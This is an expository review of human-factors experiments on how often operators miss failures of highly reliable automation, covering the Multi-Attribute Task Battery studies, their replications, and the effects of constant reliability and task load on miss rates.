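# How often operators miss failures of highly reliable automation: evidence from multitask and process-control experiments

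## What counts as missing an automation failure, and how is it measured?

In cockpits and control rooms, an automated system commonly monitors a process for faults and either corrects them or reports them to an operator. The operator is there in case the automation fails, but also has other work, such as steering, answering the radio and managing fuel. When the automation does fail, the fault goes unattended unless the operator notices it. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have recreated this situation in the laboratory and counted how often people miss the fault.

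### A gauge drifts and no warning comes

Suppose an operator is monitoring a temperature gauge for a simulated aircraft engine. The pointer normally hovers around the middle of the scale. A fault in the simulated system, called a *malfunction*, moves the pointer off centre, where it stays until it is corrected. It counts as a malfunction whether or not the automation handles it. Usually a red warning light comes on and the computer brings the pointer back within four seconds. In an *automation failure*, the automation does not report the malfunction, or reports it wrongly, so the operator has to act. For example, the red light may stay off and a green light marked "OK" stay lit while the pointer remains off centre. An operator who does not press the key for that gauge in time commits an *omission error*, or miss.

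Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) used this display in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the second report in a series for the US Navy. They scripted 16 malfunctions into every ten-minute block. The automation handled 14 of them in one condition and 9 in another. *Reliability* is the share of malfunctions that the automation handles correctly in a stated period, so it was 87.5 per cent in the first condition and 56.25 per cent in the second. Reliability is *constant* if it stays the same in every block and *variable* if it changes from block to block.

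The *miss rate*, or omission probability, has a different denominator. It is the probability of an omission error given that the automation has failed, so at 87.5 per cent reliability it is calculated over only the two malfunctions per block that the computer did not handle. If $r$ is the reliability and $m$ the miss rate, the share of all malfunctions that nobody handles is $(1-r)m$. An operator who misses half of the failures at 87.5 per cent reliability leaves one malfunction in sixteen unattended. With the same miss rate at 99.9 per cent reliability, the figure would be one in two thousand. The operator and computer together can therefore leave very few malfunctions unattended even when the miss rate is high. A high miss rate matters most where a single unattended fault is a disaster.

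Some automation also gives a diagnosis, which makes a second kind of mistake possible. An operator who acts on a wrong diagnosis or recommendation makes a *commission error*, for example by repairing a valve that an automated aid reports as leaking when the real fault is a blocked valve elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that imperfect decision aids lead people to make both omission and commission errors. The gauge task above involves no diagnosis, so it can produce only omission errors.

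### The word "complacency"

Aviation used the term "complacency" for the operator's part in such misses well before anyone measured them. In 1976 it was one of the categories for coding behaviour in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports. Parasuraman and colleagues quote the coding manual, which defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a lapse of attention, and the word "may" means that a case can count as complacency without the lapse. A coder working from a written incident report would struggle to tell the three apart.

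Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 conference paper whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety, and he called for experiments. More than a decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented their experiments as the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance.

The experiments did not settle what "complacency" means. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, lists several things that writers have equated with it, including overconfidence, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness. According to SKYbrary, critics regard complacency as a "folk model", a popular notion so loosely defined that it can be found behind almost any accident. Some experimenters instead define it by the outcome. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots on a flight simulation, equate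 automation-induced complacency with the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Complacency defined this way is easy to measure, but it cannot explain why operators miss malfunctions, because it just means that they miss them.

Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition of complacency has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring is less frequent than some standard or optimum requires, and the system's performance observably suffers as a result. A miss by itself satisfies only the last part. The operator may have looked at the gauge without registering that it was off centre, or may have been checking at a sensible rate but looking elsewhere during the critical ten seconds. To call the miss complacent, an experimenter needs a record of the checking and a standard to compare it with. Researchers still dispute what the standard should be, and whether it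 is a mistake to check a reliable machine only rarely.

Parasuraman and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the checking separately. In another experiment in the same report, 24 young adults used automation that worked except for small planted irregularities: a target that drifted slowly, a gauge that the computer corrected late, and a pump that came back late. After some of the blocks, the researchers asked participants which irregularities they had noticed. Participants reported 50 per cent of those in automated tracking, 40 per cent in automated gauge monitoring and 25 per cent in automated fuel management. These percentages are not detection rates for failures, because a late correction required no action and the answers depended on memory as well as on looking. They suggest that people follow an automated task only in part, even when they expect questions about it.

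### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Many experiments on missed failures use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a computer program from NASA's Langley Research Center. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) presents the MATB as a set of tasks that resemble a flight crew's work and that people without pilot training can do. Arnegard (2014) describes each window of the original version. This NASA contractor report dates from about 1990, and only its web copy is dated 2014.

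The monitoring task is in the upper left window. It has a green light that should stay on, a red light that should stay off and, below them, four vertical scales with moving pointers. The participant presses a key when a light changes or a pointer shifts away from the centre. The tracking task is to the right. The participant uses a mouse or joystick to keep a moving target inside a small rectangle. In the communications task, the participant hears recorded messages with call signs and radio frequencies over headphones, retunes a radio when a message is for their own aircraft, and ignores the rest.

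Fuel management is the most complicated of the four tasks. A diagram shows six tanks and eight pumps. The two main tanks should each hold 2,500 gallons, but each loses 800 gallons a minute, so the participant must keep refilling them from the supply tanks. Each pump moves fuel in only one direction, at 400, 600 or 800 gallons a minute. The participant can keep the levels right in several ways, all of which require some planning.

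In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the first report of the navy series, Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992) rewrote the program so that software could take over any task except communications and experimenters could script automation failures into the gauge task. The experiments on complacency use this setup. The computer monitors the gauges while the participant steers with the right hand and runs the pumps with the left. The tasks compete unequally for attention because the target drifts visibly towards the edge of the window if the participant lets go of the joystick, whereas nothing happens for minutes if the participant stops looking at the gauges.

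The battery is still in use. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, had 31 people perform a modified version in which the participant takes over the steering whenever the autopilot fails.

In a simulated process plant, such as the spacecraft life-support system AutoCAMS, conditions change slowly, so a fault may show only gradually in the readings. The operator must also call up data not shown on the main screen and work out which component is at fault, often with an automated aid that proposes a diagnosis.

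### How long is "in time"?

Every miss rate depends on the deadline for responding. In the original battery, a drifting pointer corrected itself after 20 seconds and a changed light after 15. Parasuraman and colleagues cut the time for pointers to 10 seconds, so noticing a pointer after 12 seconds would count as a detection in the original program and a miss in their revision. In the current version of the software, experimenters can set the deadlines in a configuration file. The user's guide by Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues (2011), *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance and Workload*, lists values of 10 seconds for scales, 15 for lights and 30 for radio messages.

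A participant who goes by the pointer alone, and not by the lights, has only six of the ten seconds to respond to a failure. The computer takes four seconds to put a pointer back, so the participant can't be sure that it has not acted until those four seconds have passed.

When a participant detects a fault, the pointer jumps back to the centre and stands still for a second and a half, which confirms that the key press worked. A missed fault corrects itself and the pointer returns to its normal range, so participants who were looking elsewhere never learn that they missed anything and have no reason to check more often. A miss in the MATB is a failure to respond within the window. Many real faults persist or get worse until somebody finds them, and participants might well have noticed some of the MATB faults half a minute later if those had persisted too. Smith and colleagues avoided a sharp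 cut-off in their incentives by fining participants for every second that any part of the system spent outside its normal state.

Researchers also need to count false presses, since a participant who hit all four keys every few seconds would detect nearly every malfunction. Parasuraman and colleagues recorded both detections and false presses, along with cases in which someone noticed a malfunction but pressed the key for the wrong gauge. These wrong-key errors were rare, and researchers have to decide whether to count them as misses.

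### How many failures, and compared with what?

At 87.5 per cent reliability, each participant meets two automation failures in a ten-minute block. One person's detection rate for a block can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so the researcher has to average over blocks or people to get a usable figure. In the second navy report, the automation ran for ten blocks before the experimenters switched it off, so a participant met 20 failures in the high-reliability condition and 70 in the low-reliability condition. More failures give a steadier estimate, but they also give the participant more chances to learn that the computer is fallible. Even the high-reliability rate is unrealistic, since no airline would keep equipment that failed twelve times an hour. Some experiments therefore stage a single *first failure*, the first that an operator meets after a period in which the automation has worked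 correctly.

A miss rate also means little without a *manual baseline*, the performance on the same malfunctions without automation. If people miss a third of all drifting pointers without automation, missing a third with it is no sign of complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues measured this baseline in eight students. The students detected close to 100 per cent of the malfunctions when the gauges were their only task, and still more than 93 per cent when either tracking or fuel management was added. Accuracy dropped a little further with all three tasks, though with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. The effect on speed was clearer. The first added task slowed each response by about 1.5 to 1.75 seconds, and the next by about as much again. Most of the slower responses still fell within the ten-second window, but with a five-second window many of them might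 have counted as misses.

The comparison with the manual baseline is fair only if nothing but the automation changes, which is usually not the case. During manual practice in the second navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention. When the automated phase began, they told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, and to supervise the gauge automation because it was not completely reliable. Any drop from the baseline therefore includes the effect of this change in instructions. Automation also reduces the work at the gauges, since every malfunction needs a key press under manual control but only one in eight does when the automation is 87.5 per cent reliable.

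### Share of failures or share of people?

Misses can be counted by event or by participant, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose ten people each face ten automation failures, and fifty of the hundred failures go unnoticed. The miss rate by event is 50 per cent whether everyone missed five or five people missed all ten of theirs and the other five missed none. But the share of participants who missed at least one failure is 100 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. An employer who wanted to reduce misses would redesign the task in the first case and might look at selection or training in the second.

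Even if everyone has the same miss rate, the gap between the share of failures missed and the share of people who miss at least one grows with the number of failures. If each person misses each failure independently with probability $m$, the chance of missing at least one of $k$ failures is $1-(1-m)^k$. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and 20 failures, that is 88 per cent.

The unit also decides how much the data are worth. A hundred failures spread over ten people are not a hundred independent observations, because a person who missed the last one is more likely than average to miss the next. If $n$ people meet $k$ failures each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two outcomes from the same person, the data carry about as much information as

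$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent failures. When five people miss everything and five miss nothing, $\rho$ is 1 and the hundred events are worth ten.

An experiment with one failure per person avoids this difficulty because each participant contributes only one event, but it yields little data. If 10 out of 20 people miss their single failure, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent. The same result could arise if ten of them would always miss a failure and the other ten never would, or if all twenty would miss half the time. It also measures something different from an average over 20 failures in a row. By the twentieth failure, a participant has probably caught a few and knows that the computer lets faults through, whereas someone facing a first failure has only seen it work. Converting one figure into the other would require an assumption about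 how quickly people learn from the failures they catch.

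## How much does unchanging reliability raise the miss rate?

In the best-known experiment on the gauge task, participants who supervised automation with unchanging reliability missed far more failures than those who supervised automation whose reliability went up and down every ten minutes. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported this as the first of two experiments. The second navy report, by Parasuraman and colleagues a year earlier, almost certainly describes the same experiment and gives the procedure in detail. A later review that shares an author with both publications, *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008), lists the same 24 participants, reliability levels and sessions for the first 1993 experiment as the navy report does. Those 24 participants and the 16 in the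 second experiment add up to the 40 in the 1993 article.

### The design

The participants, adults aged 19 to 43, practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes and received feedback on their performance. The computer then took over the gauges, and the participants backed it up while steering and managing fuel by hand. The instructions and ten-second deadline were the same as those described in the previous section.

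Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions of three ten-minute blocks. Each block had 16 malfunctions, four on each gauge, at unpredictable times. In the constant group, reliability was high in every block for half the participants and low in every block for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between high and low. All participants received the same instructions, so the variable group got no special warning that reliability would change.

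| Group | Reliability | Automation failures per block | Failures in the first ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-high | 87.5% | 2 | 20 |
| Constant-low | 56.25% | 7 | 70 |
| Variable, starting high | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2, 7, 2, 7 … | 45 |
| Variable, starting low | 56.25% and 87.5% in turn | 7, 2, 7, 2 … | 45 |

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the low reliability level as 52 per cent. This is probably an error, because nine out of sixteen is 56.25 per cent and the 2008 review matches the navy report.

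The experimenters switched the automation off for the last two blocks to simulate a catastrophic failure, so each participant had to handle all 16 malfunctions per block without it.

### The results

According to the 2010 review, participants missed 67 per cent of automation failures under constant reliability and 18 per cent under variable reliability, a difference of 49 percentage points. The automation failed to catch an average of 4.5 of the 16 malfunctions in each block. At these miss rates, the constant-reliability group would have missed about three of those 4.5 per block, and the variable-reliability group fewer than one.

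Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the first block, but a significant one in each of the other eleven. After the fourth block, the variable group was detecting more than 80 per cent of failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still did not reach the variable group's level. This last result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an operator as a backup, because for those 20 minutes the participants' own monitoring was the only safeguard against malfunctions.

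In some blocks, as many as half of the constant group detected no failures. With so few failures per block, this could easily happen by chance, so it doesn't show that half of them had stopped looking. If the group had twelve members who each independently missed 67 per cent of failures, about three would detect none in a typical block. Nearly all of those would come from the constant-high half, who had only two failures to catch. The chance of six or more members detecting none in at least one of the ten blocks would be roughly one in three.

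### How precise are the percentages?

Each block had two failures, so someone who catches a third of failures in the long run would score 0 per cent in 45 per cent of blocks, 50 per cent in 44 per cent and 100 per cent in 11 per cent. Even the average of six such people could easily be 25 points too high or too low in any one block, so small changes in the constant-high group's results between blocks mean very little.

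Averaging over ten blocks helps only a little, as the formula at the end of the previous section shows. If two outcomes from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 120 failures that six constant-high participants faced would give about as much information as 18 independent failures. The 420 that six constant-low participants faced would give about as much as 19. Testing more people would improve the estimate, but even ten times as many failures per person would hardly improve it.

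On the same assumption, the 49-point gap between the constant and variable groups has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it is far too large to be a sampling accident. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the constant-high and constant-low participants, which they called somewhat surprising. But the margin of error for that comparison would be about 30 points, so they could have missed a substantial difference. Much of the argument about what caused the main result depends on there being no such difference.

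### Did the constant group simply meet fewer failures?

People detect rare signals less reliably than common ones, so an obvious explanation would be that the constant group had fewer failures to find. It did not. Averaged over the two halves of the group, its members met

$$\frac{20+70}{2}=45$$

failures in ten blocks, and each member of the variable group met $5\times 2+5\times 7=45$. Average reliability was also the same in both groups, at $(14+9)/32$, or 71.9 per cent.

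These averages rule out a simple effect of the number of failures, but not every effect. Half the constant group met 20 failures and half met 70, so no one met the average of 45. Another possible explanation is that people keep checking as long as they have recently met a run of failures, and that seven in ten minutes is enough, but the 1992 data count against it. If it were right, alternating blocks might keep everyone in the variable group alert while the constant-high participants grew less attentive. But the constant-low participants, who met the most failures, should then have done at least as well as the variable group, and they did no better than the constant-high participants.

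Parasuraman and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates during manual practice. Their response times did not differ, so the variable group had not traded speed for accuracy. The variable group also did not do significantly worse at steering or fuel management, as it might have if it had neglected those tasks to watch the gauges. The fuel evidence is the least convincing, because some neglect could have gone undetected in such a noisy measure. In the other experiment in the same report, fuel scores varied so much from person to person that an apparent benefit of automation was not statistically significant.

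### Premature cognitive commitment

The researchers had expected the constant group to do worse because of *premature cognitive commitment*, an idea the psychologist Ellen Langer proposed in 1989. When people first encounter a device in a particular setting, they form a view of it. Later, similar encounters strengthen that view, and people stop examining the device afresh. Langer thought that routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage this, and an automated cockpit has all three.

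This idea implies that, in the gauge task, people whose automation behaves the same way in every block settle early on a view of how good it is, while people whose automation keeps changing have to stay open-minded. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore predicted that the two groups would perform equally well at first and then diverge, and they did.

The groups' similar performance in the first block is weak support for the theory, because any theory would predict it. Conditions were identical in that block. Half of each group had two failures and half had seven, and no one in the variable group had yet experienced a change in reliability. The speed of the divergence is more informative, and it fits the theory less well. The groups already differed significantly in the second block, when the variable group had its first change in reliability, but a commitment built up by repetition might be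 expected to take longer. Participants also could not directly see that the reliability had changed. They could infer it only from how often the red warning light came on and from the failures they caught.

The misses of the constant-low participants are also hard to explain with this theory. Their automation let through seven faults every ten minutes. If they settled early on a view of it, they probably judged it poor, which would be a reason to check it often. The theory can explain their misses only if any settled view reduces checking, even the view that the automation is poor. This is possible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because it did not measure participants' views of the automation.

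A simpler explanation relies only on the task's feedback, which confirms catches but never reveals misses. Each catch reminds the participant that the computer lets faults through, which is a reason to check again soon. Checking can then lead to more checking, so small early differences between people can grow. At the reported detection rates, an average member of the variable group would have caught about 37 failures in the first ten blocks, compared with about 15 for the constant group. This difference in catches could also explain the incomplete recovery after the automation stopped, because it gave the variable group more than twice as much practice at catching faults by hand.

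The feedback account explains how a gap could grow, but not why constant reliability in particular would produce one. If anything, it predicts that the constant-low participants would be the most vigilant, because they had 70 chances to learn that the computer was fallible. Langer's idea therefore fits the 1992 data better on the one comparison where the two accounts clearly differ, but that comparison is also the one with the 30-point margin of error.

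### A replication with a different result for low reliability

Bagheri and Jamieson, at the University of Toronto, later repeated the experiment as closely as they could in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (2004, in the HPSAA II conference proceedings edited by Vincenzi and colleagues). They chose their sample size using a power analysis of the original data and again tested 24 people, assigning six at random to each of the four schedules in the table above. The deadline was again ten seconds, and participants again received no notice of their misses. The automation kept running for all twelve blocks, with no total failure at the end.

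The constant-high participants detected significantly fewer failures than any other group, as the original experiment would suggest. But the constant-low participants did about as well as the variable groups, which contradicts the 1992 finding that constant reliability worsened detection at both levels.

Bagheri and Jamieson also compared the constant-high participants with the variable participants using only the blocks in which the variable automation was also 87.5 per cent reliable. Everyone therefore had two failures to find in ten minutes. The variable participants still detected significantly more of them, so the number of current failures can't explain the difference. If the test compared six scores with six, as its degrees of freedom imply, the difference was about 2.7 standard deviations, which is very large.

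The corresponding comparison at 56.25 per cent found no significant difference, although the constant-low participants did worse in 11 of the 12 blocks. Those blocks are not independent evidence of an effect, because the same six people made up the constant-low group each time, and one or two poor performers could have pulled it down in every block. On the same reading of the test, the difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which an experiment with six people in each group would usually fail to detect even if it were real. The replication therefore leaves open the possibility that constancy does harm at low reliability, though its effect there is probably much smaller than at high reliability.

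The gap between the groups also did not grow measurably over time. Detection changed over the blocks, but the change did not differ significantly between groups. In the original experiment, the gap did grow, which was part of the evidence for a gradual loss of vigilance.

These results make plausible again an explanation that the 1992 data seemed to rule out. Over twelve blocks, constant-high participants each met 24 failures and did badly, while variable participants met 54, constant-low participants met 84, and both groups did well. Someone who has just met seven failures in ten minutes may keep checking through the next block, even though it has fewer. If so, regular experience of unreliable automation helped the variable group, and the changes in reliability did nothing.

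A group with constant reliability at the average level would help to separate the two explanations. The automation would fail four and five times in alternate blocks, or 45 times over ten blocks. This group should miss many more failures than the variable group if constancy is the problem, and about as many if the number of failures is what matters. Neither the original experiment nor the Toronto replication included such a group.

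The reason for the discrepancy at low reliability is unclear. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected a difference in procedure, since some details of the original experiment were not readily available. The priority given to the gauges may be one such difference. Bagheri and Jamieson describe the three tasks as equally important, whereas the original participants were told to focus on steering and fuel. People who give the gauges equal weight may notice frequent failures easily but still overlook rare ones. The discrepancy could also be due to chance, since both experiments had six people per group. Bagheri and Jamieson also recorded eye movements and trust, and concluded from these measures that poor detection was not enough to show that the constant-high participants were complacent.

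### Replications from Banaras Hindu University

Indramani Singh, one of the original experimenters, continued this work at Banaras Hindu University in India. A 2008 review by Singh and colleagues summarises two experiments he published with Sharma and Parasuraman in 2000, which compared constant with variable reliability. In one, detection declined significantly more over time under constant reliability. The other also varied how long participants practised all three tasks by hand before the automation took over. Participants missed significantly more failures under constant reliability, and 60 minutes of practice instead of 30 did not reduce the misses.

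The result on practice makes it less likely that the original participants missed failures because they were still learning to steer and pump fuel. They had only ten minutes of practice, and an hour should have removed most of that difficulty. The review also describes a study with pilots, who monitored the automation inefficiently in much the same way as non-pilots, so the misses are not limited to people new to flying tasks. These experiments show that the effect of constancy can be repeated with other participants, but they are less independent than the Toronto replication because they share researchers and task software with the original.

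*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* may well report on the same 24 people as the original experiment. According to its abstract, 24 non-pilots performed the same three tasks and detected significantly fewer failures under constant than under variable reliability. The number of people, the tasks and the result all match the original, so pooling the studies could count the same people twice.

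### Are some people more prone to it?

If misses come from an attitude towards automation, people who already hold that attitude should miss more. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman devised the Complacency Potential Rating Scale to measure it, and linked it to premature cognitive commitment. People rate how far they agree with 20 statements about everyday automation, such as the time saved by using a cash machine. Singh and colleagues report that scores are stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between two sittings.

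Prinzel, DeVries and colleagues used the scale in a 2001 NASA study, which Gawron (2019) summarises in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*. Forty undergraduates steered and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated system for failures, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. The researchers split them at the median score into groups with high and low complacency potential. The high scorers monitored less well, and the researchers concluded that personality affects whether a person develops automation-induced complacency. DeVries (2001) came to the same conclusion in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, a master's thesis apparently based on the same study.

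But the high scorers also did worse at steering, which was not automated. If their only problem had been trusting the automation too much, they would have had attention to spare for steering and should have done at least as well at it as the low scorers. Poor results on both tasks suggest a more general cause, such as low motivation or a tendency to lose concentration.

Complacency potential also correlated with scores on the study's other questionnaires, at 0.60 for proneness to boredom and 0.71 for everyday lapses such as failing to notice a road sign. The second correlation means that the complacency and lapse scores share about half of their variance. With 40 people, it would be very hard to tell whether someone missed a failure because of their attitude to automation or because they were generally absent-minded. As Gawron summarises it, the study is evidence that miss rates differ between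 people because of their existing traits, but it gives no figure for how much constant reliability raises the miss rate.

### Constant reliability at different levels

Several other experiments have compared different levels of constant reliability. None of them had a group with alternating reliability, so they cannot show the effect of constancy, but they do bear on the disagreement over the constant-low participants. In the largest of these experiments from Varanasi, Singh and colleagues tested 120 non-pilots. After 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, each participant worked with it at a constant low, moderate or high reliability. Participants missed more malfunctions when reliability was high. If the groups were equal, each level had 40 people, compared with six each in the original experiment and the Toronto replication. The result agrees with the Toronto finding that the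 level matters, and it suggests that the original experiment was too small to detect the difference.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey used a similar design at the Berlin Institute of Technology. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, they assigned participants in a multitask flight simulation to alarms that were 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 per cent reliable, while another group worked without alarms. Comparisons between the reliability levels need this manual baseline, as the original experiment did.

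In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people each monitor automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, all at once. Participants overlooked cases where the automation failed to report a real problem about two and a half times as often as they overlooked false alarms. Every automation failure in the 1993 experiment was a failure to report a problem, so its miss rates should not be applied to automation that fails by raising false alarms.

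## How much does task load matter?

The participants who missed most failures in the gauge experiments were also steering and managing fuel by hand. In the second experiment of their 1993 article, Parasuraman and colleagues removed those two tasks. Sixteen people only watched the automated gauges, for four 30-minute sessions. They detected nearly all the automation failures, whether reliability was constant or changed every ten minutes. When people also had the other two tasks, those under constant reliability had missed 67 per cent.

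The result shows that imperfect automation does not produce many misses on its own, at least with these gauges. It is weaker evidence about the effect of constant reliability, because an experiment in which everyone detects nearly every failure cannot show a difference between reliability patterns. Constant reliability might still increase misses in a single task that is harder than watching four pointers. Removing the other tasks also removed the instruction to concentrate on steering and fuel, and that instruction may account for some of the misses in the multitask experiment.

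### Two hours of watching air traffic

An earlier experiment had already found little complacency in a single task. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each with its altitude printed beside it, moved along two flight paths. The students looked for two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. For half the students, a computer message announced such pairs. The researchers told these students that the computer would miss a few and that backing it up was an important part of their job.

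The computer missed two pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The session contained 24 pairs, so the computer's reliability was 92 per cent, slightly above the high level in the gauge experiments. When the computer announced a pair, students found it in under seven seconds on average. Students without the computer took about 20 seconds in the first hour and 30 in the second.

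Students with the computer detected 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed, and those without it detected 36 of the same 40. Everyone caught the early pair. Five of the 20 students with the computer and four of the 20 without it missed the late pair, which came in the last half hour. With so few people, the margin of error on that difference is about 26 percentage points. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate drop in detection among students with the computer, though a drop as large as the one in the multitask gauge experiment is unlikely.

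Detection times are less reassuring. Students with the computer took 28 seconds on average to notice the early failure, twice as long as students without it, who took 14. By the late failure, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant, because the students without the computer had slowed down. Students had 90 seconds to respond. With a 30-second limit, many of the computer group's detections of the early failure would probably have been misses, but very few of the other group's.

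Session length is unlikely to explain the small effect, although Thackray and Touchstone warned that complacency might still be a problem in longer sessions. Their two-hour sessions lasted as long as the gauge experiments did in total, and in the multitask version of those experiments constant reliability was already worsening failure detection after about 20 minutes. The single-task version was equally long and produced almost no misses.

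The lack of competing work is a better explanation, because nothing on the radar screen drew the students' eyes away from the altitudes. From time to time, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude without any alert from the computer, so students had to keep scanning the same numbers that revealed a missed pair. They found every set of Xs, and got no slower at it over the two hours. In the multitask gauge experiment, by contrast, steering and fuel management drew participants' eyes away from the gauges to other windows.

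### Three tasks, with and without an aid

To measure automation's effect on busy people, an experimenter has to give them the same events with and without it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research agreement with NASA, describes such an experiment, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response.

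Both groups faced the same 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them: two waypoints, two single gauges in the red zone, and two occasions when three gauges went red together. Participants with the aid knew that it could miss events and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six events (41 per cent), while participants without the aid missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The difference of 38 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, based on the variance that Skitka reports.

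The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but the group missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which is 59 per cent accuracy. The group's total score is consistent only with 2.44 misses. The 65 per cent may have been taken by mistake from another result. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it 3.92 times on average, a commission error rate of 65 per cent.

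The 3 per cent error rate for unaided participants depends on lenient scoring. Skitka counted any button press as a detection, even of the wrong button, because it showed that the participant had noticed something. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the right response counted, unaided participants scored 82 per cent, so a stricter rule might have raised their error rate on the six events well above 3 per cent. The comparison is still fair because the same rule applied to both groups.

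The aid produced a net gain of five correct responses in 100, with about 11 more on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 occasions when it failed or gave bad advice. But both groups rated the tasks as equally difficult and reported equal effort. The aided group also steered no better, so if the aid freed any attention, participants did not use it for steering, and they evidently did not use it to check the aid.

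In a follow-up, Skitka gave the same tasks and the aid to 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. They missed 1.85 of six unannounced events on average, or 31 per cent, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. The scores varied far more than chance would produce if everyone had the same miss rate. The reported spread implies a correlation of about 0.3 between two outcomes from the same person or pair, the same value that the previous section assumed for illustration.

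### Automation and competing work together

The table compares these miss rates. The figures for gauges without automation come from the manual baseline in the first navy report.

| | One task | Several tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Without automation** | Gauges: close to 0%. Air traffic: 10% (Thackray and Touchstone) | Gauges with steering or fuel: under 7%, and slightly more with both. Skitka's three tasks: 3% |
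| **With automation** | Gauges: close to 0% (Parasuraman and colleagues). Air traffic: 12.5% | Gauges with steering and fuel: 67% under constant reliability, 18% under variable. Skitka's three tasks: 41%, and 31% in the follow-up |

Large miss rates appear only where people had both automation and other work. No single experiment tested all four combinations of automation and other work, so this pattern depends on comparisons between studies. Two of the comparisons are strict because both figures come from the same experiment: the air traffic task with and without the computer, and Skitka's three tasks with and without the aid. Automation raised the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points on the air traffic task and by 38 points on Skitka's tasks. The difference between these increases is too large to be due to chance, but it cannot be attributed to task load alone, because the displays were very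 different and so was the time allowed for a response. Thackray and Touchstone allowed 90 seconds on the air traffic task, while Skitka allowed only ten on the gauges.

The comparison between the two 1993 experiments is closer, since they shared a laboratory and a gauge task. But different people took part in each, and the instructions changed along with the load. A better test would assign people at random to all four cells and tell everyone to give the gauges the same priority.

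### Does each increase in load add misses?

The 1993 experiments compared one task with three, but did not test the automated gauges with only steering or only fuel management. Misses might increase gradually as tasks are added, or they might jump as soon as there is a second task.

In the manual baseline, each added task slowed responses by only a second or two. In the second navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues reduced the load by automating either steering or fuel management for ten minutes at a time while participants continued to monitor the gauges themselves. Participants responded to the gauges significantly faster during these periods. They were also more accurate, though this difference fell just short of significance. The benefit faded over four rounds of practice, which suggests that the same tasks are less demanding for a practised person than for a beginner.

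There is less evidence on how load affects the detection of automation failures. Foroughi and colleagues had 96 participants supervise automated displays under low and high workload, and participants detected failures less well when workload was high. This supports a graded effect, but two workload levels are not enough to show its shape.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh list workload among the factors in their experiment with 120 non-pilots, but they measured it with a questionnaire and did not vary it. Participants missed the most failures when the automation's reliability was constant and high, and in that condition their workload ratings fell between the first session and the last. The number of tasks a person has to watch may matter more than how hard the work feels.

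Researchers at Old Dominion University have varied load most directly, by making the steering in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery easier or harder while an imperfect alarm system helped participants with the gauges. These experiments mainly concern trust and eye movements. Karpinsky and colleagues found in 2018 that with harder steering, participants looked at the gauges less often and trusted the alarm system less. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, suspected that harder steering had led people to put steering first. He told some participants to do so and others to treat all the tasks as equally important. Among those told to treat the tasks equally, harder steering lowered trust in the alarm system's performance.

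Sato scored responses to correct alarms and false alarms, so his experiment gives no miss rate for faults that the system failed to report. Karpinsky and colleagues' finding is still relevant to why busy people miss failures. Under high load, people looked at the gauges less, but they also trusted the alarms less, so greater trust does not explain the change. Harder steering seems to draw people's eyes away from the gauges regardless of how much they trust the automation.

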